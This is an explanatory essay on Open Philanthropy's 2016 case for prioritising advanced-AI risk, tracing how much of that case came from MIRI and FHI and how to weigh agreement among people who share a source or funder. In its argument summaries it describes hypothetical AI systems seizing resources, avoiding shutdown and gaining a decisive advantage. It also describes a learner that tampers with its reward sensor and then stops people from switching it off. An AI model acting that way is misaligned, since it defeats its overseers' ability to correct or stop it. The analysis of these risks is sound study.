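# Open Philanthropy's 2016 case for prioritizing AI risk and its debt to MIRI and FHI

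## The funder, the two institutes and the AI risk argument

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is an American grantmaker that advises the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, on giving away most of their fortune. In May 2016 its head, Holden Karnofsky, announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that it would make the risks of advanced AI a major priority that year. Two small research centres, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, had been arguing for years that such risks deserved attention. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded and directed FHI. Karnofsky had known the institutes' argument since 2007 and had publicly rejected MIRI's case for funding in 2012. By 2016 he had changed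 his mind, and Open Philanthropy went on to fund both institutes.

### The funder and how it chose causes

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld were analysts at the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates when they found it hard to work out where to give their own money. In 2007 they started GiveWell, a non-profit that looks for the charities with the best evidence behind them. Tuna came across it in a book by the philosopher Peter Singer, according to a profile in Stanford Social Innovation Review, and joined its board in 2011. She and Moskovitz set up their foundation, Good Ventures, the same year. In a conversation published by Stanford PACS (2026), Tuna recalled that they had partnered with GiveWell instead of hiring their own foundation staff.

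The joint project began in September 2011 as GiveWell Labs, a research arm open to any kind of giving. It took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and, according to GiveWell (2017), became an independent organisation in June 2017. For most of that history its people worked mainly as what Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) calls "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". The couple behind Good Ventures supplied the money, and the staff did most of the work of finding and comparing places to give.

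Three people therefore led the choice of causes: Tuna, Karnofsky and Alexander Berger, who had joined GiveWell straight from university. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that Open Philanthropy had designed its process to put major weight on the views of individual leaders, and that his own move from sceptic to advocate had been a major factor in its taking on AI risk. He thought this weighting proper, and elsewhere compared Open Philanthropy to an investment firm, where a change in how the leadership sees the world changes the strategy. So the funder's policy followed one man's opinion to an unusual degree, though he described his views as fairly representative of those of colleagues working on the cause. He left Open Philanthropy in April 2024.

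The staff compared causes on three criteria, which Coefficient Giving (2025) still uses in much the same words:

- Importance: how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply.
- Neglectedness: how little philanthropic money already goes to it, on the view that a dollar goes further where few others are giving.
- Tractability: how much further progress a funder could buy.

All three criteria are stand-ins for cost-effectiveness, which nobody can measure directly for most of these causes. Karnofsky thought climate change was obviously important, but he judged other problems of similar size more neglected and more tractable, so it did not become a focus area. Farm animal welfare did, partly because the whole movement had been spending no more than $25 million a year on it. The team listed global catastrophic risks in a spreadsheet, including geomagnetic storms, nuclear war and famine,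 and chose biosecurity and AI as focus areas.

Neglectedness is an awkward criterion for a case like AI risk, because when hardly any computer scientists worry about a danger, a funder has a reason to step in but also a reason to wonder whether the danger is real. For years Karnofsky gave more weight to the second reason before he settled on the first.

### The two institutes

MIRI was founded in 2000 and was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence when Karnofsky first heard of it. Its staff worked on how to build a machine more intelligent than people that would still act in human interests, using more mathematics, formal logic and philosophy than is usual in machine learning. FHI opened in 2005 within Oxford's philosophy faculty and studied a wider range of questions about humanity's prospects, including AI and other threats to its survival.

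MIRI and FHI were both tiny, and a funder who wanted to talk to people who had thought about AI risk for years had few options. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 investigation that shares its main title with the 2016 announcement, reports that MIRI raised $1,237,557 in 2014. That was a little less than the year before, when a single donor had given about $525,000. FHI had an annual budget of about £700,000 (roughly $1 million) in 2013. The investigation also lists the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Future of Life Institute in Boston and Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, all of which were too new to have a budget figure.

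FHI closed in April 2024. MIRI still exists, but its people have grown much more pessimistic. By 2023–24 they had concluded that human extinction was the default result of further AI development, and they turned towards governance and public communication. In 2025, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### The argument in five steps

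Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote separately but agreed closely on the main argument. Karnofsky skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before its release in 2014 and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, but clearer and more careful. Open Philanthropy referred readers to that book and to Yudkowsky's 2013 *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* for fuller versions of the argument.

1. Machines may come to exceed human ability. The supporting thought is about our own species. People probably owe their hold over the biosphere to intellect, and the welfare of other animals now depends on what people want. Only a short stretch of evolution separates humans from their hominid ancestors, which suggests that the gain in intelligence was small on some absolute scale, and yet its consequences were enormous. A machine only somewhat more capable than people might then have very large effects too.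 Open Philanthropy credited Yudkowsky and Bostrom with being the first, to its knowledge, to make these points.

2. Ability does not guarantee good goals. Yudkowsky's word for a system whose objectives match human values was "friendly", and the claim is that power alone does not make a system friendly. Bostrom calls the general idea the orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The worry is not that the machine would misunderstand its makers. It would pursue exactly the goal they had given it, and that goal would be slightly wrong.

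3. Most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown. Whatever a system is trying to do, more matter, energy and computing power will usually help, and a system that someone has switched off achieves nothing. Bostrom's term for this is instrumental convergence. He offers two deliberately simplified cases in *Superintelligence*. In one, an AI with the goal of evaluating the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, turns the Solar System into computing hardware, including the atoms of the people who wanted the answer. In the other, a factory AI that must maximize paperclips converts the Earth and then much of the observable universe. Neither machine bears anyone any malice.

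4. The change could be fast. Bostrom argues in the fourth chapter that the passage from roughly human-level machines to far more capable ones might take very little time. Part of his reason is that nobody knows how hard it would be to improve the software of a system that is already at human level. The first such system might then gain what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could stop it. Engineers usually make things safe by watching them fail and fixing them, and a quick enough transition would leave no time for that.

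5. Specifying safe goals is hard. Nobody has a complete written statement of what people value, and an instruction that leaves something out may be dangerous in the hands of a very capable system. Bostrom went through many strategies for dealing with this and found substantial difficulties with them. This step is at the heart of the value alignment problem, the difficulty of giving a powerful AI system the goals its makers intend.

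Bostrom concludes that such a system could cause human extinction. How much weight that risk should get against, say, malaria is a separate question, which his earlier essay bears on. *Astronomical Waste*, about five pages long, argues that anyone who wants to maximize total welfare should put reducing existential risk first, meaning the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A reader can accept all five steps and reject the essay, or vice versa.

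The steps depend on each other. If the second and fifth hold but the fourth fails, the result may be a series of badly behaved products that people notice and correct, which would be serious but not obviously fatal. In its 2015 investigation, Open Philanthropy acknowledged several ways the argument could fail. The advantages of intelligence beyond the human level might be limited, though its staff thought this unlikely. A system with a bad goal might satisfy it by tampering with its own reward signal and leave the rest of the world alone. Progress might be slow, as it was in chess, where programs took decades to get from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. The second and third steps also assume an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions by predicting their consequences and scoring them. Narrower systems that only analyse and advise might arrive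 first and change the situation, which was close to Karnofsky's own objection in 2012. The staff still concluded that plausible risks with extremely large stakes were worth preparing for despite the uncertainty.

### From 2007 to September 2016

Most of these dates come from Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, Karnofsky's long personal account from September 2016. The account is based on his recollection, which he qualifies with "as I recall" for the early years. From 2010 on, it can be compared with public documents.

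- 2007: people from the circle that later became part of effective altruism, a movement for using reason and evidence to do as much good as possible, introduce Karnofsky to Yudkowsky's views on AI. Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman are among his contacts there. They also point him to Bostrom's essay.
- June 2010: in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky writes that AI carries enormous risks and upsides and that it is a shame many people laugh off the subject. He does not think the Singularity Institute a strong opportunity for donors.
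- 2011: GiveWell staff hold conversations with the institute in February, and with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to it. GiveWell Labs starts in September.
- 2012: Karnofsky publishes a long critique of the institute.
- 2013: GiveWell moves from New York to San Francisco, and Karnofsky begins to meet more people who work professionally on AI. He and two science advisers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, meet MIRI to discuss its strategy.
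- 2014: a first investigation of AI risk begins in January. Between February and April the staff interview three senior computer scientists, Tom Mitchell, Stuart Russell and Tom Dietterich. In June Karnofsky writes that he hopes to make AI risk a priority if his current guess holds up. Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- 2015: the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico at the start of the year persuades Karnofsky that his earlier view was wrong. Open Philanthropy then helps to fund that institute's research grants and pays Daniel Dewey to map the field.
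- 6 May 2016: Karnofsky announces the priority. In a companion post of the same day, Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines "transformative AI", roughly, as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.
- 6 September 2016: he publishes the account of how he changed his mind.

### Two questions about the case

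The chronology alone does not show how much of the 2016 case came from MIRI and FHI. Karnofsky met the argument through people close to MIRI, and nine years later he wrote that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about the issue than Bostrom or the relevant staff at MIRI. But he resisted the argument for much of that time, and when he changed his mind he cited what he had heard about researchers' attitudes, how people received a book, and reports from a conference. The case also included the deliberate misuse of AI by governments or other organisations, which Open Philanthropy thought potentially as important as loss of control but which neither institute had made a major focus.

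It is also unclear how much later agreement counts as evidence when it comes from people the funder supports. Karnofsky saw part of this problem in May 2016, before the large grants began, when he listed the risk of an "echo chamber" among his reservations. He thought his closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community might reinforce his view of the cause too much. Grants make agreement harder to interpret, because a researcher funded to study AI risk may have reached the view alone, taken it from Bostrom's book, or kept working on the subject mainly because someone was paying for it.

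Neither answer would show whether the argument is right. An argument's soundness depends on its premises and logic, however many people repeat it, and dismissing it because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. Its origin does matter to a listener who cannot check the premises, as Karnofsky at first could not. In 2007 he felt unqualified to judge MIRI's ideas, so he judged the organization instead, and took its lack of impressive endorsements as the most important fact about it. Later, as his opinion of the effective altruism community improved, he became more inclined to believe that its arguments were careful. Both times he judged claims by who was making them. That is reasonable in moderation, but it works best when those people have a record of being right or wrong on similar questions, and in 2016 nobody had one on machines more capable than people.

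## The 2016 case, step by step, and where each step came from

Karnofsky made the case in two posts on 6 May 2016. In the companion post he defined transformative AI and estimated how soon it might arrive, and in Open Philanthropy's announcement he made the argument about risks. He did not number his steps, but apart from plans and caveats, the two posts come down to seven premises. He rarely said where an idea came from. The origins are easier to find in the investigation that Open Philanthropy published in August 2015, because in some of its 51 footnotes the staff credited particular people with particular points. An essay on "hits-based giving", which Open Philanthropy published a month before the announcement, also helps trace the last premise.

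| Premise | What Karnofsky claimed | How sure he was | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transformative AI is possible | AI could bring a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | Confident; he expected experts to accept it in principle | People around MIRI introduced him to the idea of extremely powerful AI in 2007; the term and its definition are Open Philanthropy's |
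| 2. It could come soon | At least a 10% chance within 20 years | Moderately robust for 10%, highly robust for 1% | Mainly the technical advisers; a survey by Müller and Bostrom gave minor support |
| 3. Misuse could be catastrophic | Governments, terrorists or others could do nearly limitless damage with it | No probability given | Mainly Amodei, with some points from Steinhardt |
| 4. Accidents could be catastrophic | A very capable system could pursue a flawed goal | Not highly likely overall, perhaps likely enough to matter a great deal | Mainly Yudkowsky and Bostrom, with technical points from Steinhardt and Amodei |
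| 5. Few people work on this | The cause is highly neglected, above all by philanthropists | Fairly strong, with plenty of room for doubt | Open Philanthropy's own study of the field |
| 6. Useful work exists now | Researchers can already work on relevant technical problems, and probably on policy | A "reasonable amount of potential"; long his biggest reservation | Mainly machine learning, through Amodei and Steinhardt |
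| 7. A philanthropist should accept a risky bet | The cause deserves more senior staff time than any other that year | Very worth the risk, though much room for debate | The history of philanthropy and the example of venture capital |

### What counts as transformative

To judge importance, Karnofsky first asked what the most significant developments in history had been and whether anything in a given field could compare. He thought the answer was no for most causes. The biggest policy changes his staff had considered in the United States were worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and he was looking for something larger. The agricultural and industrial revolutions qualified because each had changed civilization permanently. People brought both about largely by finding and spreading new technologies. Both happened within the last 10,000 years or so, and the second within the last 300,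 so he did not think anyone could dismiss a third such change as unprecedented.

This rough definition leaves a lot to judgment, and he added a more detailed one. AI counts as transformative if at least one of these is true of it:

- It could do everything that human scientists need to do, without their help, to develop another technology, and that technology turns out to be the main driver of a change on the scale of the two revolutions.
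- It could do, without help and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of its wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a change, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

He noted that neither definition strictly implies the other, but he thought anything that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one too.

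Bostrom's "superintelligence" sets a much higher bar. His book defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. His survey with the philosopher Vincent Müller used a lower standard, "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a system that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Karnofsky thought either would probably count as transformative, but that a system could be transformative and fall well short of both. One of his examples is a system that reads the scientific literature, comes up with hypotheses and designs experiments to test them. It might speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did while lacking many ordinary human abilities.

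The wide definition strengthens the claim that transformative AI could come soon, because there are more routes to it than to superintelligence. Karnofsky said that this mattered to his view of the timing. But the definition weakens the argument about accidents, because he thought a global catastrophe by accident made sense only for some kinds of transformative AI. The chance that the sort of system in Bostrom's book will exist within 20 years is presumably lower than the 10% for transformative AI, and he gave no figure for it.

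In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky recalled that when he first heard MIRI's views in 2007, he accepted that extremely powerful AI seemed possible in principle and found it easy to imagine that it would be among the most important developments in history. He had therefore accepted most of the first premise nine years before the 2016 case. The comparison with two past revolutions gave him a way to measure the idea, so he could discuss the size of the change without settling whether a machine would have a mind like a person's or be better than people at everything.

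### The 20-year estimate

Karnofsky gave two lower bounds for the chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2036. He was fairly, but not highly, confident that a maximally thorough investigation would lead to an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would lead to an estimate of at least 1%.

He tried to show that he had reasons for the 10% beyond not wanting to say zero. He had argued for years against what people in MIRI's circle call Pascal's mugging, an argument in which a tiny, unsupported probability of an enormous payoff dictates what someone should do. So he gave lower odds to other developments that might seem about as likely as transformative AI to someone who had not investigated. For example, he put the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years at 5% or less. In September, Open Philanthropy published his observation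 that key staff at MIRI and FHI also expected to offer positive arguments for probabilities of at least 1% or 10%, rather than rely on infinitesimal ones. He had come to think they held themselves to a standard much like his own.

Karnofsky's estimate came mostly from long discussions with his technical advisers. FHI contributed less, through a survey in which Müller and Bostrom asked prominent AI researchers for the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The median answer for 10% was 2024 and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky had major reservations about the survey, chiefly that the researchers were answering off the cuff, and he gave his advisers' views much more weight. Still, he said he would have thought about the issue quite differently if the surveys had pointed to a much later date. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director before he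 joined GiveWell as an analyst, wrote the review of forecasts that Karnofsky relied on.

This premise supports more of the case than any other. It makes the cause urgent, since Karnofsky believed that philanthropy often takes decades to produce results, so 20 years is a short time for a funder. The possibility that transformative AI might arrive within 20 years also greatly weakens an objection he had long taken seriously, that its methods would be so different from today's that current technical work would be useless. Without the estimate, he wrote, AI would probably still be a focus area, but he would not rank it as highly.

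### Misuse

The first of the two major risks in Open Philanthropy's announcement is misuse. Transformative AI could speed up the development of an enormously powerful technology, which would then be available to authoritarians, terrorists or anyone else seeking power. Karnofsky thought the damage could be nearly limitless and perhaps permanent. But he gave no probability, and he did not want misuse to dominate thinking about AI any more than it should dominate thinking about other powerful technologies.

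The 2015 investigation is more concrete. Governments could use machine learning to sift surveillance data. Attackers could exploit the growing number of internet-connected devices. An advanced system might take over much of the management and strategy of a country's military, and if one nation expected a rival to get there first, that expectation alone could upset nuclear deterrence. Amodei told the staff that this might be one of the most understudied and serious risks of advanced AI, and also one of the hardest to do anything about. Steinhardt supplied the reasoning on cyberattacks. A small group could carry one out with AI's help, and nobody could control the spread of the software as governments control nuclear material, because software needs no special raw material. The attackers would not need many computers of their own, since they could take over other people's. The largest network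 of hijacked computers to date had linked 30 million machines.

In this discussion, Open Philanthropy wrote that misuse had not been a major focus for MIRI or FHI. In a footnote, it cited a conversation with Amodei as the basis and added that he had reviewed the section and approved the paragraph. So the judgment came from the adviser who was urging Open Philanthropy to give misuse more attention, and the staff did not say they had checked it against the institutes' publications. The judgment is still plausible, because MIRI worked on how to build a machine with the right goals, a problem that would remain even if everyone involved had good intentions.

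The misuse argument also draws a little on Bostrom. The abilities that would make AI dangerous in a government's hands, such as strategic planning, social influence, hacking and research, are the same ones the staff had listed a page earlier, citing a table in *Superintelligence*, as abilities a runaway system might use. But this influence is slight, since anyone could draw up such a list. More importantly, the argument doesn't depend on the harder parts of Bostrom's, such as the claim that a machine would acquire goals its makers did not intend. Someone who expects AI systems to do exactly what their owners want has, if anything, more reason to worry about who the owners are.

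Karnofsky also mentioned unemployment and inequality but set them aside for the time being. He expected these effects to develop gradually enough for people to respond, to be less extreme than those of misuse or accidents, and to attract more attention from others.

### Accidents

Here the debt to the two institutes is largest. The 2015 investigation has seven bullet points in favour of taking loss of control seriously, and the footnotes make it possible to sort them by origin:

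- Two of the points concern human intelligence and its evolution, and the staff credited both to Yudkowsky and Bostrom. They called them "impressions", and said that they had not documented the factual claims behind them.
- A very capable system could use abilities such as planning, persuasion and hacking to gain power. The staff cited *Superintelligence*.
- Nobody clearly knows how to build an advanced agent that avoids these problems. The staff could not easily summarize their reasons. They referred readers to *Superintelligence* for more evidence, and to an argument by Steinhardt.
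- A system that learns from experience and runs much faster than a person could change too quickly for trial and error. An engineer can show that a bridge is safe from a few known properties of its materials, but there is no such short list for a machine that acts everywhere. This is Steinhardt's.
- People may lose the ability to understand or intervene in the automated systems they delegate to, as the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010 suggested on a small scale. This is also Steinhardt's.
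- Leading researchers had signed an open letter in January 2015 whose accompanying research document mentions loss of control. That document suggests that researchers extend or critique the approaches of groups such as MIRI, and Bostrom was among the signatories.

Four of the seven points therefore trace back at least partly to Yudkowsky or Bostrom. The two stories illustrating the danger, about the Riemann hypothesis and the paperclip factory, come from a single page of *Superintelligence*. Open Philanthropy added that Stuart Russell had expressed similar concerns, but in the February 2014 conversation notes it cites, Russell refers to the "paperclip argument" and names Bostrom's work as its source. Russell also gave a reason of his own, that nobody knows how to write down what a machine should value, and that teaching it with rewards only moves the problem, because someone must still define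 when it has earned a reward.

Steinhardt's argument about values is probably the best technical addition to the inherited case. A learning system gets its facts from data, and when it has a fact wrong, its predictions fail and it can correct itself. A wrong value doesn't make its predictions fail, so the system gets no similar signal to correct it. Steinhardt concluded that the gap between a machine's knowledge and its values is fundamental and would not close just because the technology improved. He shared Bostrom's worry about specifying goals and added an explanation of why ordinary progress in machine learning might not remove it.

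By May 2016 the argument no longer used the examples of human ancestors and paperclips. Open Philanthropy's announcement instead describes goal-directed systems that pursue their assigned goals in increasingly effective and unexpected ways. Harm could come from a mismatch between the goal the programmers intended and the one they formally specified, which is the old argument in the field's terms. It could also come from a system's failure to notice that its circumstances have changed, which does not require a wrong goal. Karnofsky understood this to be a weakness of many AI systems that were already highly capable, and Amodei and Steinhardt had listed robustness to changes of context as a research area the year before. Karnofsky also explained that testing might not help because bad behaviour can be hard to tell from clever behaviour and may emerge only in complicated real situations. Institutions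 racing to deploy their systems might also not take enough care.

He also gave speed a smaller role than Bostrom, whose argument relies heavily on a fast transition. In the announcement, he said that rapid and unexpected progress might amplify the risks but would not necessarily be an issue.

Karnofsky's rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident "does not have a high overall likelihood", though it might be likely enough to matter a great deal given the stakes. He had encountered very large differences of opinion on the question and could imagine changing his mind within a year or so. This sounds far milder than Bostrom, who wrote that the outcome could easily be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct. Part of the difference is that they were answering different questions. Bostrom was describing what to expect if nobody made a special effort to give the machine good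 goals, while Karnofsky's estimate already allowed for the precautions he expected people to take. Someone could hold both views, but they would need a reason to think the precautions will work. The only reason Karnofsky gave was that he expected many people to be intensely aware of the risks by the time transformative AI was close.

### The system that tampers with its own reward

Open Philanthropy's announcement explains one example of an accident for readers without a technical background. The example concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called the reward. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, had built a system of this kind that learned to play Atari video games. Its reward was the score, its only actions were game controller moves, and it became very good at many of the games.

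In a game, the only way to raise the score is to play well. But suppose a later system acts in the wider world, receives its reward through a sensor, and learns well enough to work out how the sensor operates. It could then alter the sensor to always report the highest possible reward. After that, it would have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off or repairing the sensor, since either would lower the reward. Mathematically, this is a correct solution to the problem its designers set, which was to get the largest possible reward. Tests might not reveal the strategy, because a system would need a lot of ability and real-world data to find it. Karnofsky described the research problem as designing a learner that pursues an actual goal in its surroundings, which it can observe only indirectly, rather than the signal that stands in for that goal.

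In 2015 the staff had counted the same behaviour as a reason to doubt that a catastrophe would follow. Karnofsky's version differs in that the system also protects its arrangement. Whether that happens depends on how the system plans. One that cares only about the next few moments of reward, or doesn't know that people can switch it off, would probably do nothing. Its owners would notice that it had stopped working and fix it. A system that plans far ahead and understands its own situation has to deal with the people who could interfere.

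Karnofsky cited nobody for the example, but the argument was already in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom discusses a "wireheading" AI, one that stimulates its own reward directly, as a case in which a seemingly harmless goal leads a system to turn large parts of the universe into infrastructure. Open Philanthropy had quoted that passage in a 2015 footnote, so the staff had read the reply to their own doubt. By 2016 Karnofsky seems to have accepted a moderate version of it, though he left out the scale of Bostrom's scenario.

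### Few people, and something for them to do

Karnofsky argued that few people were working on the problem mostly by describing the field. A large and growing amount of research was being done on AI, but little of it was about risks. A few organisations focused on the risks, but most had connections to the effective altruism community, and few of their staff had substantial experience in mainstream machine learning. Mainstream researchers had little professional incentive to work on the subject. Elon Musk was putting time and money into OpenAI, then a new non-profit research company, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other private funder on a similar scale.

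He included a fair objection to this premise. Several well-funded laboratories and many researchers had said they wanted to help, and they might end up covering everything that mattered. When the Future of Life Institute offered Musk's earlier gift of $10 million as research grants, about 300 teams applied for nearly $100 million. That demand could be a sign that academics were already interested, but it also meant that most of the teams would get no grant.

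The premise owes little to MIRI's or Bostrom's arguments, although the small size of their institutes is part of the evidence for it. Daniel Dewey, who had mapped the field for Open Philanthropy, had worked at FHI and been a research associate at MIRI. That background could affect which work he regarded as relevant, though not how much money he found in an organisation's budget. The field looks a good deal larger if it includes general research on making machine learning reliable than if it includes only work on loss of control.

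Useful work was harder to establish. Karnofsky had long thought the cause important and neglected, and doubted that anyone could do much about a technology that might be a century away. The 20-year estimate reduced that doubt, and so did conversations about open technical problems. The announcement lists a number of these:

- teaching systems what people value, for instance by inferring goals from behaviour, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning;
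- building agents that do not seize control of their rewards and do not have unreasonably far-reaching effects;
- making machine learning easier to understand, and able to cope with, or at least detect, inputs very unlike its training data;
- specifying formally what a system should do and verifying that it does it;
- a better theory of what properties a powerful system ought to have;
- an approach that the researcher Paul Christiano had described in a series of blog posts.

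On 24 June Karnofsky added a link to a new paper on the subject, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

The 2015 investigation had a shorter list of five areas, and Open Philanthropy said who had suggested each. Learning values came mainly from Steinhardt, and calibration, meaning a system's ability to tell when its own predictions are doubtful, came mainly from Amodei. Both suggested the other three: understandable decisions, robustness to changes in context, and better user interfaces. The staff mentioned MIRI's research agenda separately and did not draw on it for the list. The methods therefore came from machine learning, but one of the main problems the advisers applied them to, giving a machine the right values, was one that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had been raising for years.

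Karnofsky was less sure about policy. He tentatively thought that people could usefully study which uses of AI to worry about and how governments and companies should respond. But he feared that funding this work could do harm, because people paid to think about misuse have an incentive to draw attention to it, which might lead to regulation he thought premature. Even if all of this failed, he saw value in having more technically trained people who had thought about the risks.

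### A risky bet

A cautious funder could accept all the earlier premises and still decline, so the last premise is that Open Philanthropy should be willing to take risks. In its essay on hits-based giving, Open Philanthropy compares a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths with one that has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both grants prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so a funder who wants to do as much good as possible should be indifferent between them. Karnofsky thought philanthropists should often prefer the second kind of grant, because governments and investors are worse placed to make it.

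His evidence was historical. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research on crop yields that many people credit with starting the Green Revolution. Katharine McCormick was, by one biographer's account, the only funder of the crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. American conservatives spent heavily for years to change the legal profession, with no way of knowing whether it would work. He also compared philanthropy to venture capital, where a few big successes make up for many failures. MIRI and FHI play no part in this argument, and he had earlier thought that his main disagreement with MIRI's supporters was over appeals to tiny probabilities.

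The argument resembles Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, since both weigh a small chance against a very large result. Bostrom's result is large because of all the people who might live in the future, whereas the main text of Karnofsky's two posts does not count future people and describes changes on the scale of the industrial revolution. I do not think the historical cases apply very well to AI risk, though, because the Rockefeller Foundation could see the harvests, while if no AI catastrophe happens, nobody may ever know whether the grants helped prevent one.

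Open Philanthropy was mainly betting staff time on AI. Dewey would work on it full-time, and Karnofsky and his colleague Nick Beckstead, who had come from FHI, would each give it significant time. Karnofsky considered senior staff time scarcer than money. For 2016, Open Philanthropy also expected to recommend at least $10 million in grants in each of three other areas, criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and biosecurity. Karnofsky planned a formal review of the AI work after about a year.

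This premise also lowered the standard that the other six had to meet. According to the essay, a funder looking for hits should not require strong evidence, defer to expert opinion or go to great lengths to avoid echo chambers, though it would be a bad sign if no experts agreed. Karnofsky accepted that outsiders might see a poor decision based on speculation and agreement among friends, but he thought a funder who always avoided that appearance would miss some of its best opportunities.

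### The case without MIRI and FHI

If Open Philanthropy had taken nothing from MIRI and FHI, the accident premise would be weakened most. Steinhardt's points about speed, opacity and values, together with the worry about changed circumstances, would still make a respectable argument that advanced AI could fail in harmful ways, but most of the reasons for thinking that such a failure could be global and permanent would be gone. The other premises would be largely unaffected.

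Karnofsky did no arithmetic of this kind, but a rough calculation is possible. In 2015 the staff thought misuse was potentially as important as loss of control. If the two are equally important, removing loss of control from the case halves the importance of the cause. Lowering the chance of transformative AI within 20 years from 10% to 1% divides the near-term part of that importance by ten. Karnofsky called the cause something of an outlier in importance, so halving its importance would hardly matter. That conclusion depends on the two risks being equal, however. If loss of control makes up nine-tenths of the danger, removing it cuts the importance by a factor of ten.

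The greater loss would be that Open Philanthropy had less to fund. The technical problems that had helped change Karnofsky's mind about tractability were mostly about preventing accidents. Without a catastrophe to prevent, companies that want reliable products have their own reasons to pay for much of that research. The remaining work would be on misuse, which Amodei had called among the hardest risks to address and where Karnofsky feared doing harm. That would probably support AI as one focus area among several, with grants for policy research on surveillance, cyberattacks and military use, but it is hard to see it supporting the largest share of senior staff time.

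The changes in Open Philanthropy's priorities during 2015 fit Karnofsky's 2016 account, in which the inherited argument was enough to make AI a candidate and the 20-year estimate was necessary for its high ranking. By early 2015 he had accepted that the value alignment problem was a real risk, but had not yet changed his mind about how soon transformative AI might come. At that point Open Philanthropy gave its highest priority to hiring someone for biosecurity, and AI was a second priority alongside geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. By that September, according to GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015), AI had joined biosecurity at the top. The timeline was not the only thing that changed in between, since Karnofsky had also worried that Musk's gift had left the field with enough money, and the staff spent part of the year finding out whether it had.

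Neither exercise removes the institutes' influence on what Karnofsky was thinking about. Open Philanthropy said its staff were already broadly familiar with the arguments about AI when they began to investigate global catastrophic risks. They started by asking why computer scientists had not engaged with those arguments. Amodei and Steinhardt might have raised misuse and unreliable machine learning with Karnofsky anyway. But both had gone with him to meet MIRI in 2013, and nobody can now say what the three would have discussed if MIRI had not existed.

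## How much agreement counts when people share a source or a funder

Several of the people whose agreement Karnofsky valued in 2016 had already met MIRI's staff or worked at FHI. How much their agreement counts depends partly on how they formed their views, and philosophers disagree about how to weigh it. The basic tool is a rule of probability that needs only multiplication.

A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1:9, one chance that a claim is true against nine that it is false. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 2 turns 1:9 into 2:9, or about 18%. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, because the evidence was equally likely either way.

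### When a second voice adds something

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree. One tempting method is to count heads, and he showed with the likelihood ratio why that can go wrong. Suppose X endorses a claim and then Y does too. The ratio for the pair is the product of two fractions (the vertical bar means "given that"):

P(X agrees | true) / P(X agrees | false) × P(Y agrees | X agrees, true) / P(Y agrees | X agrees, false)

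The first fraction is what X's opinion is worth alone. Y therefore adds something only if the second fraction is greater than 1, which means:

**P(Y agrees | X agrees, claim true) > P(Y agrees | X agrees, claim false)**

Goldman's first example is a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes. Each disciple is exactly as reliable as the guru, but a thousand of them add no evidence to his opinion, because they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong. Both sides of the inequality therefore equal 1. The same is true of a rumour when everyone who repeats it heard it from the same source.

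A less obvious case is when Y agrees with X only some of the time, perhaps 80% or 40%, and so seems to think independently. If Y is as likely to agree when X is wrong as when X is right, Y's agreement still adds no evidence to X's opinion. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

Goldman's test allows Y's opinion to be correlated with X's. Two people who are each right five times out of six must reach the same conclusion at least two-thirds of the time, even if they never talk, because both are good at the subject. Independence is therefore more usefully defined as conditional: given that the claim is true, learning X's opinion does not change the probability of Y's, and the same holds given that it is false. Goldman's test requires only that Y be somewhat more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong, which is enough for Y's opinion to add evidence.

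He describes two ways this can happen. Y may reach the claim independently of X, as a second eyewitness does, or a scientist who runs a separate experiment. Or Y may hear X's reasons, think of objections X never considered, and accept the claim after answering them. The second way matters more for AI risk, where hardly anybody reached their view entirely independently of Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

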